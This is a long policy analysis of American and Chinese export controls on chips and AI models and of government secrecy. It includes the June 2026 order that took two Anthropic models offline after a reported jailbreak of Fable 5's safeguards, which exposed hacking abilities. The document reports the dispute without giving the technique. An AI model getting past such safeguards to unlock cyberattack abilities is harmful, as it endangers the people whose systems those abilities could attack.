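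Diplomacy is another reason for secrecy. American controls work badly if a Dutch or Japanese company can sell a substitute, so officials may need to bargain with allies before they show anyone a draft, and allies bargain less freely in public. Licence files also contain trade secrets, such as prices, customers and product plans.

None of these reasons justifies all of BIS's secrecy. The risk of stockpiling is a reason to tighten controls without warning, but not to loosen them that way, because buyers don't need to rush before a ban ends. Protecting a trade secret in an application can justify redacting a price, but not withholding the total number of chips approved. Negotiations with allies are a weaker reason for secrecy, or no reason at all, once they are over.

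Haste and secrecy also do harm. Officials lose outside advice, as Pozen worried they would, and so make avoidable mistakes. The few companies that know about a draft can lobby against it without opposition from smaller competitors. Without a public record, it is difficult to find out afterwards whether a decision was based on intelligence, a phone call from a chief executive, or both.

### The 2015 proposal on intrusion software

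BIS has sometimes asked for public comment before adopting a control. In December 2013 the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control surveillance and hacking tools, partly because companies were selling them to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" roughly as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that either extracts data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

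BIS published a proposed rule to put this into American law in May 2015 and allowed 60 days for comments. It received more than 260, most of them critical. Defenders also write attack code, and on a natural reading of the proposal, a researcher in Texas would have needed a licence to explain such code to the German company whose product it attacked. Google objected that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, and that its own engineers in different countries could have trouble discussing flaws with one another.

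BIS replied that it hadn't meant to restrict ordinary security research, but the commenters had objected to the text, and they seem to have been right. Later that year Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because complying with Japan's version of the same controls was legally difficult.

BIS promised in July 2015 to rewrite the proposal. The government then decided that the problem was in the international text and went back to the other Wassenaar countries. In 2017 they agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. BIS issued an interim final rule in October 2021 that added an exception for many legitimate exports, and the rule took effect in March 2022.

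The public comments exposed a serious mistake that diplomats had made in private and BIS had then copied. They also contributed to a delay of almost seven years, during which the United States did not apply the control. A delay that long would be far too long for AI chips, where a new generation appears every year or two. But most of it came from renegotiating with some forty countries. BIS knew it had a problem by the end of the two-month comment period.

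### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The interim final rule, which ran to more than 200 pages, divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy almost none, and everyone else, including Poland and India, faced limits on the total computing power they could import. The rule also put model weights on the export control list for the first time, covering closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations but not open-weight models.

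BIS accepted comments until 15 May, the day companies had to start complying with most of the rule. Oracle had publicly attacked the draft more than a week before the rule was announced, so it evidently knew a lot about it. On the day of the announcement, Nvidia complained that officials had drafted the rule "in secret". That complaint could still be valid even though both companies had an obvious interest in selling more chips. The governments of the middle group perhaps had a better grievance, since many of them learned their rank at the same time as the public.

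The Trump administration announced on 13 May, two days before the deadline, that it was rescinding the rule. BIS said the rule had "stifled American innovation", as quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and argued that the ranking had damaged relations with dozens of countries. It promised a replacement. The rescission removed the list entry for model weights, so officials who wanted to restrict particular models in 2026 had no published rule about models to rely on.

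The thresholds in this case were public and precise, but there was no exchange of arguments before officials committed themselves. BIS abandoned the rule before it had to answer the comments on it, and did not ask for comments on abandoning it. A new president might well have thrown out the rule even after a full comment process, but he would also have had to set aside a record of evidence, including whatever the middle-ranked countries and smaller cloud companies had been able to show about the limits.

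### Bargaining over the H20 and H200

The government made its next decisions on chips in negotiations with the companies. In July 2025, shortly after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had persuaded him to accept less. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation setting out the arrangement.

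Lawyers doubted that the payments were legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for considering a licence application. But it was unclear who would sue, since the companies had agreed to pay and preferred keeping 85% of the revenue to making no sales.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. The details came later, and in early January, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026), neither the Commerce Department nor the White House responded to questions about what security requirements the licences would contain. The administration's general defence was that the chips were generations behind the latest technology.

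In mid-January, BIS published a final rule that replaced a presumption that officials would refuse such licences with case-by-case review, subject to conditions. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that the Chinese buyer had to have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The rule was a clear improvement on the H20 arrangement because anyone could read and criticise its conditions. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned at a hearing that China would likely overtake the United States if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely.

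Readers of the rule still could not tell how BIS was applying it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed to Congress that Chinese firms had bought some H200s, but the number was not made public. According to *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026), a brief from FDD, a think tank that opposes the sales, Kessler said there had been "very few shipments".

Mast made the licence figures public on 19 November under the Export Control Reform Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that 150,000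 of the approved chips were for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 were for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the department added some of the approved buyers only after they had got their licences.

Kessler's statement may have been accurate. The entries run from December 2025 to May 2026 and are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and the Chinese government had its own reasons for discouraging purchases. But a lawmaker who heard "very few shipments" in July would hardly have guessed that BIS had approved almost 880,000 chips. Shipments measure what China has gained so far, but the number voters can hold officials responsible for is approvals, which measure what the US government is willing to let China have.

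It is hard to identify any harm from releasing the totals. Chinese buyers already know what they have ordered, and their government can ask them. Customer names are more commercially sensitive, since a list of Nvidia's buyers would help AMD's salespeople, but BIS could have published quarterly totals without naming anyone.

### Congress asks for a say

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act within two weeks of Trump's H200 announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compares the bill to the way Congress oversees arms sales. It would apply to chips at least as capable as the H20, and would give two committees 30 days to review and potentially block licences, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill, but Mast's committee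 approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, Roll Call (2026) reported. The bill would also write some of the H200 rule's security conditions into law so that a future administration could not drop them quietly, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026).

The bill would let more people know about a licence before it takes effect, which matters in Pozen's account of shallow and deep secrets. The public would not learn anything from this change alone, and committee members might become another small group for chip companies to lobby. In the same month the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which Rozenshtein describes as extending export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Congress would then openly decide a question that the Commerce Department had otherwise answered by letter.

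By December lawmakers were asking whether anyone had enforced the existing rules. Investigators from two House panels interviewed Huang under oath on 1 December, and the panels published the 253-page record within days. EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026) reports that, by the panels' count, Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, answered questions for nine and a half hours the next day. According to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026), Representative Gregory Meeks, the Democrat in line to lead the Foreign Affairs Committee from January, concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance, since Huang had named Teter and Teter had denied having the role. Mast raised similar concerns.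 Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

Huang's defence was that Nvidia did not know its chips were reaching forbidden buyers in China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator demanded the Commerce Department's confidential letters to the company, which would show what officials had told it. Members of both parties wanted evidence of any government contact with Nvidia about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that American officials had investigated over possible smuggling. If the department warned Nvidia clearly, Huang's defence is weak; otherwise, the department needs to explain why it didn't. Keeping the letters secret protects whichever of them was at fault, and it is not obvious what else it protects now that the investigation is public knowledge.

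The two panels were still urging Congress to pass an export control law by the end of the year.

### China's draft of October 2026

In October 2026, China's government published more about its proposed AI export controls than the United States had published about several of its own decisions. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. They attached the list to their announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), and invited anyone to comment by email, fax or post from 16 October to 15 November.

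The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the catalogue's prohibited part also includes the core technology of large models trained on the most sensitive national data.

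Many of the thresholds are numbers. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in a Chinese magazine, the draft restricts a large model's core technology if the model used at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters (learned numbers) or ranks among the world's ten most capable. The abandoned American rule also used the 10^26 figure. For AI agents, the tests include whether the system can break a task into 20 or more steps with stated levels of accuracy and whether it can coordinate at least 60 agents at once. A developer can check most of these figures itself. The ranking is less helpful, because a competitor's release can change which models are in the top ten, and leaderboards disagree.

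The draft's exemptions are broad. It leaves out technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. MOFCOM explained in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of questions and answers, that a foreigner who uses a restricted Chinese model through an app, a website or a programming interface is not receiving an export. Installing such a model on computers abroad would count as an export, though licensing would be easier where the company uses its own cloud. China thus publicly clarified how its controls treat remote access, which American law had left unclear.

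The ministry acknowledged that it had privately consulted research institutes, industry associations and the main companies before it invited public comments. In July, Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) relayed a report that the companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. As in Washington, the largest firms had access to officials before the public did. The announcement does not commit the ministry to publishing the comments or answering them, which an American agency must do under notice-and-comment rules. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the previous version, notes that the catalogue does not explain how officials review exports of restricted technologies. Other laws and regulations cover that review.

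From the day the draft was published, before there was a final rule, companies had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports they had started but not finished. They had to name the recipient, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. This applied to selling ownership of a technology, licensing it for use abroad, or giving a foreign party control of the company that owned it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the duty as lasting until the final rules.

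Registration partly solves the stockpiling problem. Officials can publish a draft and listen to objections while still seeing who is rushing to export technology. Formally, though, registration gives them no power to stop those exports. It would do less for American chip controls, since a supplier could register 240,000 chips and ship them all before the ban began. To prevent that, BIS would have to require licences during the comment period, which is roughly what an interim final rule already does.

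Besides the three kinds of transfer, the registration duty covers any other case in which the ministry requires registration "by notice or other means". The announcement does not require the ministry to publish such a notice, so a Chinese company could receive the equivalent of an "is informed" letter. On the published terms, however, the company would have to register the export rather than wait for a licence.

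## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that a foreigner querying a restricted model over the internet is receiving an export. Anthropic responded by switching off its two most powerful models for everyone. Under China's October draft, by contrast, a foreigner querying a restricted Chinese model over the internet is not receiving an export.

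### From release to shutdown

Mythos 5 was so good at hacking that Anthropic let only selected organisations use it. Fable 5, released to the public on 9 June 2026, was the same model with safeguards meant to prevent users from accessing those skills. Officials were already nervous about who had access to Mythos. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that officials had considered export controls a few weeks earlier because a South Korean telecommunications company could use the model, and had held off when Anthropic revoked the company's access.

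On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told the administration that its researchers had jailbroken Fable, meaning they had got past the model's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

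Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without describing it. The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) conflates the call and the letter, saying that BIS gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the directive. If the source is right, the 90-minute deadline was set in the phone call and passed almost three hours before the letter arrived.

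Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or transferring it "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story that News Times reposted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its customers by nationality at such short notice, so it cut them all off. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script was querying Fable once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

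Commerce issued the order in a letter, although some later commentary says there was no written order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the next day that Commerce had sent the letter, and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. Lutnick later referred in public to "the June 12 letter". The mistake is understandable, since the first demand came by phone and Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak.

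### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser but still co-chaired a presidential advisory council, gave the government's side on social media on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way through the guardrails separating Fable from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Sacks said officials asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said Amodei refused, and the administration then "reluctantly" imposed the control. Sacks said the jailbreak gave access to a working cyberweapon, and he thought the refusal odd from a company that had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

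Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, previously known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Before the release, the American and British governments and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and argued that recalling models because of them would stop nearly all new releases.

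The two accounts are mostly compatible, although Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thought they could not both be true (Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*). A company may refuse to fix a flaw urgently because it thinks the flaw is trivial, and a source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of that attitude. The accounts differ mainly on how much the jailbreak let people do.

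The little outside evidence on whether Amazon's report justified the order favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents, but Anthropic had chosen to show it to her. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. They signed within two days of the order, so few of them can have studied the report.

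Officials weakened their case by giving several reasons for the order, which could all be true but would justify controls of very different lengths. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which no repair by Anthropic could achieve. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan (2026)) relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Anthropic said that nobody had raised this with it. In July Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global (2026)).

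Many people suspected the order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. In August a federal judge called the Pentagon's measures illegal and baseless (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Her ruling concerned the Pentagon rather than Commerce, and Commerce's reversal of the export order in less than three weeks is some evidence against revenge. Even so, outsiders were understandably reluctant to take the government's word.

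### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to the company again, exempting its foreign employees and a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable stayed blocked, so the model without the safeguards returned first, which makes sense if officials trusted known users more than they trusted Anthropic's filters. By September, according to Protect Democracy, neither the partners' names nor the criteria for choosing them were public. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 to its own short list of government-approved partners on 26 June, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes.

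Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In his letter, which Frenkel and Swanson of The New York Times saw, he said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also added new classifiers, filters that detect and block certain kinds of request, and warned that some routine coding and debugging would temporarily go to another model, Opus 4.8. The filters lend some support to Sacks, because Anthropic evidently could tighten its safeguards within weeks. They don't show that the original gap was serious, because a company whose best product is offline will inconvenience some programmers to settle even a weak complaint. Fox Business wrote in *Trump administration lifts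 Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear what had changed officials' minds.

### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One was an export regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22. It allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, or serve their purposes. Reuters reported that Lutnick named this risk, and Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. The reports are compatible because he named the kind of risk the regulation requires but offered no evidence of it.

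The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the public record gave some support to the claim of danger, given reports about the models' hacking abilities. But its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using a provision about particular countries to require licences for every foreigner in the world. The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Toronto, and that a company unable to check a customer's nationality can't check his employer either. That is a fair reason to go beyond the listed countries, but it doesn't apply well to Anthropic's own staff, whom the company can identify, or to the British AI Security Institute, which lost access while testing the models.

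The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the section sets out for identifying such technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Kessler answered in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required, since a letter does not need the sign-off that a licence does. He may well be right about letters under section 744.22, but it is less clear how that answers the question about section 4817, because someone still had to decide that Fable was an emerging technology.

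Neither provision helps the government unless Anthropic was exporting something. Lutnick could restrict exports, re-exports and transfers of items covered by export law, so the order depends on whether someone who uses Fable receives such an item.

### Whether using a model is an export

Model weights fit export law best, because sending a copy abroad is much like sending a blueprint. But customers who use Fable over the internet never receive the weights. As Rozenshtein points out, a control on the weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people needed to fix the problem. It is also less clear that weights count as "technology", which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick's letter did not identify such an item. The definition does mention "models", but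 it has done so since at least 1996, long before models like Fable existed.

A foreigner inside the United States receives a deemed export only if someone releases technology or source code to them, so the question for ordinary customers is whether a prompt and a reply amount to a "release". Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access to technology is not one, because it reveals nothing. Fable's users see an answer, while its weights, architecture and source code stay on Anthropic's servers. Customers abroad are in a similar position. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, BIS did not treat the use of cloud software as an export.

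The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival can gain much of the original model's ability without access to its weights. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this, so it could hardly dismiss the risk.

Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code that computers can run but people mostly can't read. An expert can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code a release of technology, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answers one.

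This works well for foreigners inside the United States but less well for customers abroad, because a company that sends object code overseas is still exporting software. A concern about distillation also fits this case poorly. A rival could have distilled most of Fable's abilities from its permitted answers, however good the safeguards were. The same concern would therefore justify restricting many other models, and it would remain after Anthropic fixed a jailbreak.

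Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which the model's answer is itself the export. If Fable writes code for a cyberattack, that code may be information necessary to use a controlled item, and the user plainly receives it. But this theory supports controlling only dangerous answers, and most of Fable's answers were not dangerous. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, so the argument again depends on the disputed jailbreak. Lutnick's letter also named the two models without specifying any kind of answer.

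The think tank IAPS finds it unclear whether the letter covered remote use, because the licence requirement applied to "sending or taking" a model out of the country (IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*). If remote use wasn't covered, Anthropic cut off its customers unnecessarily. However, Lutnick's second letter strongly suggests that it was covered, because the letter exempted partners who used Mythos on Anthropic's servers, and they would not have needed an exemption if remote use required no licence.

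Other laws would not obviously have served him better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but such sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. The Commerce Department thus had a decent argument for controlling the weights, a possible one for controlling some answers, and a weak one for controlling all use by all foreigners.

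### The Remote Access Security Act

In January, the House had voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act to address this gap, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate a foreigner's use of a controlled item over a network if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, told the House that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). On 25 June, almost two weeks after the Anthropic order, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to close the "loophole".

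If Lawler was right, Lutnick used a power in June that the House had voted in January to create. The House vote is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and one chamber's opinion in 2026 cannot settle what a 2018 statute means. But BIS's own opinions also support Lawler's reading.

The Senate's version would not have authorised the order. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it in December 2025 (US Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). According to IAPS, it covers foreigners tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea who reach items on the control list by renting computing infrastructure. Fable was not on the list, its customers were paying for a finished service, and most had no link to those countries. The House text is broader and appears to cover software used over the internet, which would include models. Members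 who spoke for it talked mostly about Chinese companies renting American chips, so they may have voted for broader controls than they discussed.

The House bill also requires the Commerce Department to keep two congressional committees informed of planned "regulations" on remote access. A letter to one company is arguably not a regulation. If it isn't, a future secretary could repeat the June order with clear legal authority without telling either committee beforehand.

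### The Legion LegalTech suit

Anthropic negotiated with the government, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, filed its suit in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company's developers included Canadians working from Canada. They would have lost access even if Anthropic could have cut off only foreigners, so the government could not easily blame the harm on Anthropic's decision.

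Legion asked the judge to set the order aside. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under export and emergency economic law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress had given export controls an exemption from that Act in 2018. Legion probably had a better chance of winning by showing that Commerce had plainly gone beyond the statute. Its case on this point was stronger than most challengers' because there were doubts about whether a prompt and a reply are an export.

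Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no judge decided the point. One of Legion's lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). The government can often end such a case by withdrawing the order, and a customer who sued to get the model back has little reason to continue just to set a precedent. The threat of such an order remains useful to the government. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary review process.

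### What secrecy changed

Outsiders could raise some doubts about the order without seeing its text. On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein correctly guessed what kind of letter it was and questioned whether remote use was an export, but he had to analyse several possible orders because he couldn't read the real one. Once the letter was public, lawyers could see that Lutnick had used a provision about certain countries' spies to restrict Canadians, and had not said which controlled item the models helped anyone to make or use. Two days after publication, the four House members sent their twelve questions, citing sections of the law in several of them. Even they said they were relying on public accounts and conversations with experts.

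Publishing the letter did much less to settle the facts. Krikorian complained that there was still no published threshold, no technical finding and no way to contest the decision. John Gruber took a different view in *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on his technology blog Daring Fireball. He doubted that anyone outside could say whether such a broad ban was warranted, and argued that AI companies should not be the ones to judge when their models have become too dangerous. He is right that an elected government should have the last word. Anthropic largely agreed, and had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. But voters can hold a government responsible for a decision only if someone independent can examine it, even if the public cannot. A judge or a cleared committee could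 have read Amazon's report in private, and the House members offered to hold a classified session.

If the threat was as grave as Sacks said, ordinary notice and comment would have been absurd, since a 60-day comment period would have left a working cyberweapon on sale for two months. Even a day's delay might have mattered. But Commerce could have published the letter that night with almost no risk, because it did not explain how to jailbreak anything. Announcing a flaw usually sends attackers looking for it, but the models were offline by 10 p.m., and Anthropic had already said publicly that the government suspected a jailbreak. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and nobody has pointed to any resulting harm.

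If the threat was minor, the order was a harmful mistake, and secrecy made it harder to correct. Defenders lost a tool they were using to repair software. Krikorian's colleagues at Mozilla had fixed 271 bugs in a single Firefox release with help from an earlier version of Mythos. Politicians in Europe concluded that Washington could cut off services their countries had come to depend on, and Nolan describes renewed calls there for home-grown models.

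Commerce could also have followed the letter with a general rule, as BIS did for chips six weeks after its first letter to Nvidia in 2022. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, where BIS could publish the technical parameters that worry it. OpenAI and Google would then have known whether their models were at risk of the same treatment, and their lawyers could have objected to the wording. Precise parameters might have helped foreign intelligence services, as the NSA's threshold might, but that is a reason to word them carefully or leave some out, rather than to keep regulating through individual letters.

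## Pre-release review against a classified threshold

Ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a gentler process for reviewing powerful models before release. The order is public, but very few people can read the test that determines which models it covers or the rules for the review.

### What Trump ordered

Section 3 of Trump's order, as sent to the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process and design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The benchmarking process is in effect a set of secret tests of how good a model is at hacking. In the same 60 days, the agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

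The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The drafting is a little unclear about whether the director sets the threshold, judges each model against it, or does both. The tests concern only cyber capability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could teach someone to make a nerve agent would not qualify.

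VandeHei (2026) argues in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the best models by attacking them, which is a practical reason for choosing the NSA. But the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that foreign companies may hesitate to hand a model to an American signals intelligence agency. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute liked the voluntary approach but called the director's discretion a "dangerous precedent". O'Brien (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that Londoño feared the government could use this discretion against companies it was quarrelling with, such as Anthropic.

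Under the framework, a developer should be able to ask whether a model it is building qualifies, give the government access if it does, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get it early. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Two clauses near the end of the order weaken that assurance for companies. One preserves departments' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls against a developer that declined to take part. The other states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that felt coerced would need some other legal ground to sue.

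Trump's order classified only the scheme's benchmarking, and it let officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some outsiders can learn about that too.

### Thirty days before what

Under the order, the government gets access to a model for up to 30 days before developers plan to release it "to other trusted partners". Ropes & Gray read this correctly, but many summaries get the timing wrong. O'Brien's report for the Associated Press, for example, describes a review of up to a month before a model's public release.

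Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 March. According to the usual summary of the order, the public could have it by 31 March. Under the order itself, only the partners could have it then, and there is no limit on how long their exclusive access can last. The two readings give the same public release date only if the developer skips the partner stage. If the partners had exclusive access for two months, the public would wait three months in total.

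The length of the window had been negotiated. According to a CNN story relayed in Times of Oman's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026), one draft in May allowed 90 days, while some companies wanted about 14. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony that month because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The 30-day window looks like a compromise, but it gave companies that cared mainly about their public launch date less certainty than it appears to.

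Anthropic was already choosing which partners got early access to Mythos. Since April it had limited the model to a group of large technology companies, banks and others, and on the day Trump signed the order it announced access for another 150 organisations. The order gave the government a say in that choice. The order's stated purpose was to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and Trump separately told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate.

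*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, describes a hypothetical case in which officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but leave out the Democratic National Committee. It gives no evidence that this has happened, but the example shows what publishing the selection criteria would achieve. If the criteria required a partner to run critical infrastructure or maintain widely used software, neither committee would qualify, and people could see that without knowing who the partners were.

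### The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse

In section 2(d), Trump ordered the Treasury to work with the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It is meant to check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first, and coordinate scanning so that ten banks don't all search the same software.

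An official told reporters that closed models, including Mythos, would search for flaws. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* adds that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build a platform where outsiders can report flaws they find with AI. According to the White House (2026), the clearinghouse was already receiving and ranking flaws by the time of the announcement.

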